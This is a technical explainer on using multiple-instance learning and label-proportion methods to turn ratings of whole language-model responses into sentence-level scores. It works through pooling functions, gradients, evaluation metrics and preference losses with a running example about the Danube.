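# Turning ratings of whole responses into scores for individual sentences: multiple-instance learning and weak supervision for generated text

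## What does one rating of a whole response leave open?

Multiple-instance learning and learning from label proportions are two branches of machine learning for data in which only groups are labeled. A training set might record that a batch contains at least one defective item, or that 30% of its items are defective, without recording which ones. The usual goal is a model that can judge single items. Multiple-instance learning grew out of a problem about drug molecules, and learning from label proportions grew out of problems such as learning about voters from election results. Researchers have since applied both to text that language models write, where the group is a response, its members are sentences, and the label is a reader's verdict on the whole response.

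### Ratings, preferences and reward models

Developers of language models collect many such verdicts as training data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual forms. A rater can score a single response from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful), or click a thumb up or down. More often, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, on a scale from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B. Some early projects used eight grades, an even number that rules out ties, but training used only which response had won. Developers can also convert ratings into preferences by pairing the highest-rated of several responses with a random lower-rated one. Lambert points out that both responses in a comparison may be wrong, and the winner merely less so.

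From these choices developers train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and puts out one number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. The link between choices and numbers is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response a hidden score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

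P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable, which means lowering the loss

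−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With natural logarithms the loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

In the standard design, the model reads the response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A small extra layer then turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single score, however long the response is.

The formula relies on assumptions that real data often break. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them, including that a single number determines every preference, that preferences are never circular, and that it doesn't matter who the annotator was. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the score also compresses many qualities into one number, so the cause of any particular choice stays ambiguous. If most winning responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model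 may learn to reward detail and politeness everywhere, even where they had nothing to do with the rater's choice.

### One false sentence in three

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to describe the course of the Danube, and gets this answer:

> The Danube rises in the Black Forest in Germany. It flows through Prague. It empties into the Black Sea.

The first and third sentences are true. The second is false because the river in Prague is the Vltava, not the Danube. A rater who knows this marks the response faulty. If 1 means sound and 0 means faulty, the training set now holds a question, three sentences and a single 0. The record would be the same if the rater had objected to the claim about the Black Forest, or to all three sentences. The missing step is credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a response are responsible for its label.

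A preference between two responses identifies the sentence responsible only if they happen to differ in just that sentence. If the answer is compared with one that says Vienna instead of Prague and is otherwise identical, the rater's choice must be about the second sentence. But two responses sampled from a model tend to differ in most of their sentences, as well as in length and tone, and the rater's choice reflects all of these differences together. Some parts of a response may also influence the choice more than others. Lambert mentions a "prefix bias" in preference data, where the opening of a response sways the rater more than the rest does.

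### Bags, instances and aggregation rules

Machine learning has a vocabulary for this situation. A *bag* is a group of items that share one label. An *instance* is one of those items, whose own label nobody has recorded. Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *FRACTAL*, a Google DeepMind paper on getting sentence scores out of response labels, treat each response as a bag and its sentences as the instances. They assume that the hidden sentence labels y₁, …, yₖ fix the label of the whole through an *aggregation rule*:

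y(response) = AGG(y₁, …, yₖ),

where AGG is typically the minimum, the maximum or the average.

The minimum suits factual consistency because a summary agrees with its source documents only if every sentence does. One unsupported sentence therefore gives the whole summary a score of 0. The Danube answer likewise scores min(1, 0, 1) = 0.

When a rating records whether a passage contains an answer, the natural rule is to give the passage the highest label among its sentences, because one good sentence is enough. Makhija and colleagues give the example of someone asking who the last people hanged in England were. A search returns four sentences: one about a working gallows in a London prison, one about the museum that now houses it, one naming two men executed on 13 August 1964, and one about an execution in Scotland. Only the third holds the answer, so the sentence labels are 0, 0, 1, 0 and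 the passage gets a 1. In another of their search datasets, relevance runs from 0 to 4, and a passage takes the grade of its best sentence.

A response's overall relevance should be the average of its sentences' relevance. A long answer with one off-topic sentence in five is still mostly relevant, and its label is the share of sentences that stay on topic. The data that Makhija and colleagues use for this task don't include even these averages, because raters only chose between two answers at a time.

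The Danube answer can illustrate all three rules, depending on what the rater judges. The last column gives the number of the eight possible labellings of three sentences that fit the label of the whole answer.

| Rule | What the rater judges | Sentence labels | Label of the answer | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Is everything in it true? | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 7 of 8 |
| Maximum | Does it name the sea the river reaches? | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 7 of 8 |
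| Average | How much of it is about where the river ends? | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 3 of 8 |

Under the minimum rule, a label of 1 means that every sentence is sound, but a label of 0 means only that at least one is faulty. For a response of k sentences, a 0 leaves 2ᵏ − 1 possible labellings, or 1,023 for ten sentences. The label therefore gives the least information about faulty responses, which are the ones people would most like to know more about. An average leaves fewer possibilities. If it shows that nine of ten sentences are sound, only ten labellings remain.

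Much of the literature uses a maximum instead of a minimum and assigns the value 1 to whatever is being detected, here an error. The two versions of the rule are equivalent, since min(y₁, …, yₖ) = 1 − max(1 − y₁, …, 1 − yₖ).

However it is written, the rule is an assumption about how verdicts come about, and it can be wrong. *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), gives the example of sorting photographs into deserts, seas and beaches. A photograph with sand but no water is a desert, one with water but no sand is a sea, and one with both is a beach, so no single patch is enough to identify a beach. Similarly, two sentences in a text may contradict each other although each looks fine by itself, in which case the fault is in the combination.

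Splitting a response into instances takes care because a sentence may depend on its context. "It flows through Prague" is true of the Vltava but false of the Danube, so a reader can't judge the sentence without knowing what "it" refers to. Makhija and colleagues therefore give their model the question or the source documents along with each sentence. They still score each sentence independently of its neighbours, and they list the loss of sequential context as a limitation.

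### Molecules and voters

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) gave multiple-instance learning (MIL) its name and introduces it with a locksmith who has to work out what shape of key opens a supply room. Every member of staff has a key that fits, but will only hand over a whole key chain. The locksmith cannot try the door, but can compare the chains and look for a shape that appears on all of them. Chains from people at other firms also help, because none of the keys on them fit.

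The application was drug design. A molecule can twist into many shapes by rotating its internal bonds, and a drug works if one or a few of those shapes fit a cavity in a much larger molecule. A laboratory test shows whether the molecule is active, but not which shape makes it active. In the paper's formal version, a molecule has label 1 if at least one of its shapes has label 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the maximum rule. The data were two sets of 92 and 102 molecules that human subjects had classed as smelling of musk or not, and 89% of the best algorithm's predictions were correct. In the same year, Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) described the problem in terms of positive and negative "bags" and tried it on tasks that included learning to recognise a person from a series of images.

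Learning from label proportions (LLP) uses statistics about groups to learn about individuals. *Learning about individuals from group statistics* (Kück and de Freitas, 2012, first presented in 2005) gives a hypothetical example in which 73% of district A voted for the "purple" party, compared with 25% of district B and 85% of district C. Census data supply the age, education and income of individual residents, but not their votes. A model can use both sources to learn how likely a given person is to vote purple. Kück and de Freitas describe this setting as similar to MIL but more informative, because each group comes with a fraction rather than just a yes or no.

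Privacy has since become a main motive. Companies release proportions to keep individual records confidential, but *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) warns that the proportions may reveal information about individuals, for instance when health authorities publish disease rates by ZIP code.

Text fits both frameworks imperfectly. The shapes of a molecule are alternative versions of one thing, whereas sentences are parts of a larger whole and depend on each other. Similarly, many LLP methods assume that instances are assigned to bags at random. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, object that real bags are rarely random, since people in one region, for example, tend to vote alike. In their experiments, methods built on this assumption did worse when it failed. The sentences of one response share a topic and an author,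 so they are very far from a random sample. Earlier work on text mostly avoided the issue by using bigger instances. Chauhan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Learning under Label Proportions for Text Classification*, for example, put whole film reviews and news articles into bags and predicted a label for each document.

### Getting the response right and the sentences wrong

A model trained on bags can predict the label of a new response or the label of each sentence in it. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes the first as the main goal of MIL and the second as the more challenging one. In LLP, the second has been the goal from the start. The 89% for musk is a result for the first task, since it counts molecules. Predictions for individual shapes couldn't be checked, because nobody can observe a single shape at work.

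A model can predict the rating of a whole response correctly and still mislabel its sentences. Suppose a model reads the Danube answer and flags the Black Sea where it should have flagged Prague. Its sentence labels are 1, 1, 0, so the minimum is 0, which matches the rater's label even though two of the three sentence labels are wrong. Carbonneau and colleagues show with a small calculation that the opposite can also happen. In a version for text, a model reads a set of responses with no faulty sentences, each a hundred sentences long, and wrongly flags one sentence in every response. It labels 99% of the sentences correctly but gets every response wrong.

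In the comparisons that Carbonneau and colleagues survey, performance on bags correlated only weakly with performance on instances. On some datasets, the best algorithm for bags was average for instances, or even the worst. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) notes that length adds to the mismatch, because each bag counts once when performance is measured on bags, but a longer bag counts more when it is measured on instances.

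LLP looks more promising. Under the assumptions of its analysis, *On Learning from Label Proportions* concludes that a model that predicts the proportions in bags well will also predict the instances well. That seems plausible, since a proportion carries more information than a yes or no. But the result depends on having many bags. In the Danube answer alone, moving the flag from the Prague sentence to the Black Sea sentence leaves the average at two thirds, so any loss computed from that average stays the same.

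### Why anyone wants sentence scores

One label per response is enough for a user who only wants the best of ten responses, but training can benefit from finer scores. When reinforcement learning uses one reward for the whole response, a low reward for the Danube answer makes the correct claims about the Black Forest and the Black Sea less likely along with the false one about Prague. With a score for each sentence, the penalty could apply only to the second sentence, which contains the error. Process reward models already do something like this for mathematics by scoring each reasoning step, but they usually need a label for every step. Makhija and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which finer human feedback of this kind improved training.

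Sentence scores also make a verdict more useful to a person, because they show which claim needs checking. A reader who is told only that a two-page answer is "faulty" has to go back to the beginning. People could label each sentence instead, but that takes more work. In the mathematics data that Makhija and colleagues use, 98,000 labels on whole solutions replace labels on 663,000 steps.

### Measuring sentence scores with AUC-ROC

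To evaluate such scores, researchers need a test set in which people labeled individual sentences. They most often report AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive examples above each cut-off against the share of negative examples above it. The area is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

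In the Danube answer, the positives are the two true sentences. If a model gives the three sentences scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, both true sentences score higher than the false one, which is the second, and the AUC-ROC is 1. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, only the first sentence scores higher than the false one, and the AUC-ROC drops to 0.5.

Accuracy can mislead when one kind of sentence is rare. Makhija and colleagues tested a scorer that looks for sentences containing an answer by measuring only how similar each sentence is to the question. Its accuracy was 0.851, close to the 0.872 of a model trained on sentence labels. But its AUC-ROC was 0.455, which is worse than guessing, while the trained model's was 0.734. Most sentences in a passage contain no answer, so a scorer can probably reach a high accuracy by rejecting nearly everything.

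AUC-ROC can also overstate how well a model locates errors when the test pools sentences from many responses. Suppose the test contains ten sound answers of three sentences each and ten answers like the one about the Danube, with one false sentence in three. A model recognises the faulty answers perfectly, but gives every sentence in them a score of 0.1 and every sentence elsewhere 0.9. Of the 50 true sentences, 30 outrank all the false ones and 20 tie with them, so the AUC-ROC is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Computed inside each faulty answer separately, it would be 0.5, because the model gives the true and false sentences the same score.

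## How does a loss on the whole response produce sentence scores?

A model can learn to score sentences without sentence labels if the scores are an intermediate step in predicting the response's label. The model scores each sentence, a pooling function combines the scores into one prediction for the whole response, and a bag loss compares this prediction with the rater's label. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The hope is that a model can only predict the ratings of many different responses if it scores their sentences well. The choice of pooling function is important because it determines which sentence scores change when a prediction is wrong.

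### One training step

The first task is to split the response into units. Splitting at every full stop wrongly breaks up decimals and computer code, so *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) uses a separate model to find the sentence boundaries. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses short segments that each form a complete unit of meaning. In mathematics, the natural unit is the reasoning step.

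Next, the model gives each sentence a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the sentence is to be sound. In the experiments of Makhija and colleagues, a pretrained encoder turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, and a small network turns those numbers into a score. Suppose a half-trained model scores the three sentences of the Danube answer 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, so the sentence about Prague already has the lowest score.

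The pooling function now combines these into a score S for the whole answer. Under the minimum rule, the obvious choice is the minimum itself, so S = 0.6. The usual bag loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −log S if the rater marked the response sound,
L = −log(1 − S) if the rater marked it faulty.

The Danube answer is faulty, so the loss is −log 0.4 = 0.92. A pooled score of 0.1 would have given a loss of 0.11.

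The last step is to work out how each sentence score affects the loss. The gradient ∂L/∂sᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as sᵢ rises, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂sᵢ = ∂L/∂S × ∂S/∂sᵢ.

The factor ∂L/∂S is the same for every sentence. It is 1/(1 − S) for a faulty response and −1/S for a sound one. Any difference between sentences comes from ∂S/∂sᵢ, which depends on the pooling function. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) calls this the responsibility that pooling assigns to each instance. With minimum pooling, S equals s₂, so ∂S/∂sᵢ is 1 for the second sentence and 0 for the others. The gradients are 0, 2.5 and 0, so training lowers only the score of the Prague sentence.

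Training changes the parameters of the model that produces the scores, not the scores directly, so the scores of similar sentences in other responses change too. This is essential because the label of the Danube answer doesn't single out the sentence that mentions Prague. With the minimum, training lowers the score of whichever sentence already scores lowest, and the evidence that this is the right sentence has to come from other responses.

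Graded labels need only a small change. For relevance from 0 to 4, Makhija and colleagues have the model predict a probability for each grade for each sentence. Since a passage takes the grade of its best sentence, they find the sentence with the highest expected grade and compare its probabilities with the passage's label.

### Minimum, product and average

The minimum follows the aggregation rule exactly, but only one sentence per response receives a gradient. The product spreads the gradient over all of them. If each sᵢ is the probability that a sentence is sound, and the sentences are independent, then the probability that all of them are sound is

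S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ, with ∂S/∂sᵢ = the product of the other scores.

In papers that code errors as 1, this formula is called noisy-OR. With error scores eᵢ = 1 − sᵢ, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₖ), which equals 1 − S.

For the Danube answer, the product is 0.43 and the loss is 0.57. The gradients are 0.85, 1.27 and 0.95, so all three scores fall, and the second falls most. Before the label is known, the chances of an error in the three sentences are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Given that the answer contains at least one error, they become 0.18, 0.70 and 0.35. (They add up to more than 1 because more than one sentence may be wrong.) Training moves the chances of error toward these revised values.

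Under the independence assumption, a long response can score low even when no sentence looks suspicious. If every sentence scores 0.95, the product is 0.60 for ten sentences and 0.21 for thirty. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) questions the assumption for sequences, since neighbouring steps tend to be correlated. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) also notes that a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to represent. Adding logarithms avoids this. Makhija and colleagues tried the product in place of the minimum on one summary dataset and got slightly worse sentence scores.

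The average is S = (s₁ + … + sₖ)/k, and ∂S/∂sᵢ is 1/k for every sentence. In the example, S is 0.77, the loss is 1.46, and all three gradients are 1.43. A more basic problem is that the average penalizes correct scores when the rater has followed the minimum rule. If the model learns the correct scores 1, 0 and 1, the average is 2/3 and the loss is still 1.10. Only the scores 0, 0 and 0 reduce the loss to zero, so training keeps lowering the scores of the two true sentences. The average suits labels that are themselves averages, such as "two thirds of this is sound", which the scores 1, 0 and 1 would fit perfectly.

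Raters may also follow a rule in between, overlooking one slip but not five. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) addressed a similar problem with images whose labels described what had happened to most of the cells. Its noisy-AND function passes the average score through an S-shaped curve, so the pooled score rises steeply once the average crosses a threshold learned in training. This suits a tolerant rater better than the minimum does. But the function uses only the average of the scores, so every sentence still gets the same gradient.

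### Why a "sound" label teaches more

Under the minimum rule, as the count of possible labellings showed, a "sound" label settles every sentence and a "faulty" label settles none. (For a rule based on the maximum, such as "does this passage contain an answer?", it is the label 0 that settles everything.)

The product makes the difference easy to see. If the rater had marked the Danube answer sound, the loss would have been

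−log(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8) = −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.8 = 0.11 + 0.51 + 0.22 = 0.84.

This is the loss that three separate labels of "sound" would give, so training on a sound response as a whole is the same as training on its sentences separately. For a faulty response, the loss −log(1 − S) doesn't split into one term per sentence. It is zero if any one score is zero, whatever the others are.

Much of the evidence about where the errors are in faulty responses therefore comes from sound ones. If many sound answers mention that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, training raises the score of that sentence wherever it occurs. Sound answers don't raise the score of the Prague sentence, so training can lower it.

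Using the minimum can prevent this. Suppose the model starts by giving the lowest score to a correct sentence, with scores of 0.9 for the Black Forest, 0.8 for Prague and 0.6 for the Black Sea. The training set also contains one sound answer in which the Black Sea sentence has the lowest score. The faulty answer pushes that sentence's score s down with strength 1/(1 − s), and the sound answer pushes it up with strength 1/s. The two balance at s = 0.5, where training stops if these are the only two answers. The Prague sentence stays at 0.8 because it never has the lowest score and so gets no gradient.

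With the product, the same starting scores lead to the right result. The Black Sea sentence is pushed down by 1.27 and up by 1.67, so its score rises. The Prague sentence is only pushed down, by 0.95. As its score approaches zero, so does the product for the faulty answer, and the downward push on the other sentences disappears.

### Between the average and the extreme

Several functions lie between the average, which spreads the gradient evenly, and the minimum, which gives it all to one sentence. The literature defines them for detection, so the formulas use error scores (0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 in the example). The pooled error score is E = 1 − S, and the loss for a faulty response is −log E.

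The generalised mean raises the scores to a power r, averages them and takes the root:

E = ((e₁ʳ + … + eₖʳ)/k)^(1/r), with ∂E/∂eᵢ = (1/k)(eᵢ/E)^(r−1).

At r = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as r grows it approaches the maximum. (*Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* places the average at r → 0, but the formula gives the geometric mean there.)

Log-sum-exp does something similar with exponentials:

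E = (1/r) log((e^(r·e₁) + … + e^(r·eₖ))/k), with ∂E/∂eᵢ = e^(r·eᵢ) / (e^(r·e₁) + … + e^(r·eₖ)).

This function goes from the average of the scores as r → 0 to their maximum as r → ∞. *Using Multiple Instance Learning for Explainable Solar Flare Prediction* (2022) calls it log-mean-exp because it divides by k. Without that division, the three error scores at r = 5 give 0.49, which is higher than any of them, and three scores of 0.9 give 1.12, which isn't a probability.

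The softmax-weighted sum is a weighted average in which higher error scores get larger weights:

E = w₁e₁ + … + wₖeₖ, with wᵢ = e^(eᵢ/α) / (e^(e₁/α) + … + e^(eₖ/α)).

The temperature α controls how uneven the weights are. A low temperature brings the weighted sum close to the maximum, and a high one brings it close to the average. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to find errors in mathematical reasoning, and proves that it can recover the instance labels under certain conditions. *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2019) traces the formula to a method from 2005.

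At α = 0.2 the weights in the example are 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23. The pooled error score is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The gradient is more complicated, because raising an error score also changes the weights:

∂E/∂eᵢ = (wᵢ/α)(α + eᵢ − E).

The bracket is negative for a sentence whose error score is more than α below the pooled score. In the example, this is barely true of the first sentence (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.31 = −0.01). A "faulty" label therefore slightly lowers the error score of the Black Forest sentence.

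Researchers disagree about whether that is desirable. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) studies linear softmax, a related formula in which each score is its own weight, so E = (e₁² + … + eₖ²)/(e₁ + … + eₖ). In a positive bag, training with this formula raises every score above E/2 and lowers every score below it. Wang and colleagues consider this right because it drives scores towards 0 and 1 and gives clear locations. Jia and colleagues see a danger in the same effect because an early wrong guess can reinforce itself, especially at low temperatures. They treat the weights as constants when computing the gradient, so ∂E/∂eᵢ = wᵢ. The gradients are then in the same proportions as for log-mean-exp with r = 1/α.

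Both arguments are sound but incomplete. Sharpening helps a model if its first guesses are mostly right and hurts it if they are mostly wrong, so the answer probably depends on how good the model is before training starts.

The table gives the results for the faulty Danube answer. A positive number in the last column means that training lowers that sentence's soundness score, and a negative number means that training raises it.

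| Pooling function | Pooled soundness S | Loss | Gradient on sentences 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0, 2.50, 0 |
| Product (noisy-OR) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.85, 1.27, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.77 | 1.46 | 1.43, 1.43, 1.43 |
| Generalised mean, r = 4 | 0.69 | 1.17 | 0.04, 2.34, 0.29 |
| Log-mean-exp, r = 5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 0.51, 2.30, 0.85 |
| Linear softmax | 0.70 | 1.20 | −0.48, 2.38, 0.48 |
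| Softmax-weighted sum, α = 0.2, full gradient | 0.69 | 1.17 | −0.03, 2.91, 0.33 |
| Softmax-weighted sum, α = 0.2, constant weights | 0.69 | 1.17 | 0.45, 2.02, 0.74 |

The losses in different rows can't be used to compare quality. The product has the lowest loss only because it makes any response with several sentences look more likely to be faulty.

### Learned weights

The functions so far compute their weights, if they have any, from the scores. In attention pooling, a separate part of the model learns the weights. In the original version, from *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), the model turns each instance (here, a sentence) into a vector zᵢ and gives it a weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. It then classifies only the weighted average of the vectors. No sentence gets its own score, so only the weights show which sentences mattered, and a large weight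 doesn't show whether the sentence counted for or against the response.

In another version, the model scores every instance and attention weights average the scores: E = Σwᵢeᵢ/Σwᵢ. The gradient then has two parts:

∂E/∂eᵢ = wᵢ/Σw and ∂E/∂wᵢ = (eᵢ − E)/Σw.

Wang and colleagues show how the second part can go wrong. Suppose the error scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, but the response is sound. The model should lower all three scores, but it can also reduce the loss by moving weight from the second sentence to the first. The pooled score then falls close to 0.1, while the second sentence's falsely high score barely changes. The model therefore no longer has to score every sentence in a sound response as sound, which was the guarantee that made these responses so useful.

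Conjunctive pooling comes from Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*. One part of the model predicts a score for each instance and another an attention value aᵢ between 0 and 1, and the bag prediction is

E = (a₁e₁ + … + aₖeₖ)/k, with ∂E/∂eᵢ = aᵢ/k and ∂E/∂aᵢ = eᵢ/k.

An instance contributes only if both its score and its attention value are high, and the product aᵢeᵢ can serve as its final score. In a sound response, the model may lower either factor, so eᵢ can stay high when aᵢ is low, but the product will be small. The attention values here don't have to add up to 1. Jia and colleagues describe a version in which they do, and which still divides by k. If eᵢ is a probability, that version can't give a three-sentence response an error score above 1/3, which would put the version at a disadvantage in any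 comparison.

Wang and colleagues tested five of these functions on sound recordings. They trained on 50,030 ten-second clips, each labeled only with the vehicle and warning sounds in it, and tested on 488 clips in which people had marked when each sound occurred. The table shows how well each function located sounds to the second. Recall is the share of true occurrences found, precision is the share of detections that were correct, and F₁ combines the two.

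| Pooling function | Precision | Recall | F₁ for location | F₁ for whole clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 49.0% | 27.7% | 35.4% | 45.3% |
| Average | 36.0% | 48.5% | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| Linear softmax | 45.6% | 42.0% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| Exponential softmax | 38.2% | 48.6% | 42.8% | 48.5% |
| Attention | 36.8% | 44.2% | 40.1% | 49.2% |

The pattern fits the gradients. The maximum trains only one moment per clip and misses most of the others, while the average raises every moment in a positive clip and produces many false alarms. Exponential softmax is the softmax-weighted sum at temperature 1, where no weight can be more than 2.7 times another, and its results are close to those of the average. In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues found that noisy-OR didn't work for location at all.

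The ranking changed, though, after training on two million clips. The average then had the best F₁ for location, 46.8% against 45.4% for linear softmax, but still raised far more false alarms. Sounds also differ from errors in text, since the sound of a passing lorry fills many neighbouring moments, whereas a false claim may take up one sentence.

### Preferences instead of ratings

When raters compare two responses, neither has a label of its own. The same method still works if the pooled scores take the place of the response scores in the Bradley-Terry formula:

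L = −log σ(S(chosen) − S(rejected)).

Suppose a rater prefers a version of the Danube answer that says Vienna instead of Prague. With average pooling, training pushes up the score of every sentence in the chosen answer and pushes down the score of every sentence in the rejected one, with equal strength. The sentences about the Black Forest and the Black Sea appear in both answers, so if the model scores each sentence separately, the two pushes on their scores cancel, and only the scores of the Vienna and Prague sentences change. If two answers share no sentences, nothing cancels, and the model again has to rely on patterns across many comparisons.

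If S lies between 0 and 1, the difference S(A) − S(B) can't exceed 1. The predicted probability therefore can't rise above σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss can't fall below 0.31, however clear the rater's choice was. Makhija and colleagues avoid this limit with the ratio form of the model, P = S(A)/(S(A) + S(B)), which reaches 1 when B's score is 0. In their experiments on preferences, a model trained with this loss alone scored sentences only slightly better than guessing.

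The way sentence scores are combined can also favour long or short responses. Earlier work in robotics added up the rewards of all steps, which makes sense for a robot that should keep walking as long as possible. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* that with positive scores, a sum favours long texts. They score single tokens, but the argument applies equally to sentences: five sentences at 0.6 add up to 3.0 and beat three sentences at 0.9, which add up to 2.7. The product in the ratio form has the opposite bias, because it amounts to adding up the logarithms of the scores, which are never positive, so another sentence can never raise the total.

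Yang and colleagues replace the sum with an average, a soft maximum or a soft minimum. They multiply the average by the mean length of the responses in the comparison, which keeps it on the same scale as the sum and lifts the limit of 0.73. Their soft maximum and minimum use log-sum-exp without dividing by length, so some length bias remains. When every token in both texts is equally good, the longer text gets a higher soft maximum and a lower soft minimum.

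They also extend the loss from pairs to rankings of K responses, using the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all K, then the best of the rest, and so on:

P(ranking) = ∏ₖ e^S(k) / (e^S(k) + e^S(k+1) + … + e^S(K)).

For two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

### When the model reads each sentence in context

Sentences such as "It flows through Prague" need their context, so a language model can read the whole response and produce a score at the end of each sentence. Jia and colleagues do this in a single pass, with a blank line after each step to mark where the model should produce a score. Because a language model reads from left to right, its internal state at that point reflects everything it has read so far. The score therefore applies to the prefix (the prompt and all sentences up to that point) rather than to the sentence.

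Jia and colleagues accept this and redefine the labels so that a prefix is faulty if it contains any error. Every prefix after the first error is therefore faulty too. The Danube answer then has the prefix labels 1, 0, 0 instead of the sentence labels 1, 0, 1, and the first 0 marks the error. This is reasonable for mathematics, because a step that builds on a wrong result is hard to call right or wrong, but it loses information in the Danube answer, where the claim about the Black Sea is true regardless of the earlier error.

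A model that scores prefixes can also reach a loss of zero under the minimum without locating the error. The last prefix is the complete response, so its label always equals the response's label, and the model can score every earlier prefix as sound. In the Danube answer this would give 1, 1, 0. Jia and colleagues observed almost exactly this when they trained a model on mathematical solutions with maximum pooling over error scores. In faulty solutions, the predicted chance of an error stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped. The model's ability to find the first error improved at the start of training and then collapsed.

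The softmax-weighted sum penalizes the shortcut more. At temperature 1, error scores of 0, 0, 1 for the three prefixes give a loss of 0.55, while the correct scores of 0, 1, 1 give 0.17. At temperature 0.2, the losses are 0.013 and 0.003, so the incentive to produce the correct scores nearly disappears. Even at temperature 1, scores of 1, 1, 1 would bring the loss to zero while wrongly marking the true opening sentence as an error. Only sound responses with similar openings can prevent this.

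*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* tries to get back from prefixes to sentences. Its model produces a running score rᵢ after each sentence, starting with r₀ for the prompt alone, and the score of a sentence is the change it causes:

cᵢ = rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁.

This seems sensible, since a bad sentence should make the response worse. The difficulty comes with pooling. If every sentence has the same weight, the sum is

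(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₖ − rₖ₋₁) = rₖ − r₀.

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. In a comparison, r₀ also cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. This leaves only the difference between the two final scores, so the loss is the same as that of an ordinary reward model for whole responses.

Suppose the running scores for the Danube answer are 0.2, 1.0, −0.4 and 0.1. The sentences then score 0.8, −1.4 and 0.5, and the Prague sentence is clearly the worst. If the running scores are instead 0.2, −0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the sentences score −1.1, 1.5 and −0.5, and the Prague sentence is the best. The sentence scores sum to −0.1 in both cases, so the loss is the same, and its gradient with respect to the two middle running scores is zero. The middle running scores may still be useful if the model carries over what it has learned from the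 endings of shorter responses, but the loss does not guarantee this.

The paper notes this problem and gives each sentence a learned attention weight wᵢ, so the terms no longer cancel completely. Each intermediate score rᵢ now enters the total with the coefficient wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁, so the loss constrains it only where neighbouring weights differ. The model also learns the weights from the same preferences, so wrong sentence scores can still fit the data if the weights adapt to them. The paper reports a 2.7% improvement over a response-level model on RewardBench, but RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two whole responses, so the result doesn't show whether the sentence scores are right.

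## Why not give every sentence the response's rating?

The simplest way to train a sentence scorer is to copy each response's label to all of its sentences and fit an ordinary classifier to the copies, as if the rater had judged every sentence. This approach uses the copied-label loss, which needs no pooling function.

The rater marked the Danube answer 0, so copying that rating to each sentence labels all three false, although two are true. Under the minimum rule, copying mislabels sentences only in responses that contain an error, but if a ten-sentence response has one error, nine of its ten labels are wrong.

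Copying the response's rating to every sentence can still work because, as with a bag loss, correct answers provide evidence that their sentences are true. Across many answers, the Black Sea sentence gets a mix of 1s and 0s while the Prague sentence gets only 0s, so the model learns to score the Black Sea sentence higher. How well this works depends mostly on the amount of data and on which sentences tend to appear together.

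### A penalty on differences between sentences

The comparison with a bag loss is easiest when the label is an average and the loss is squared error. Suppose a response has k sentences, an average label α, and model scores s₁, …, sₖ with mean s̄. The bag loss compares the two averages, while the copied-label loss compares every score with the average label:

L(bag) = (α − s̄)²

L(copied) = ((α − s₁)² + … + (α − sₖ)²)/k.

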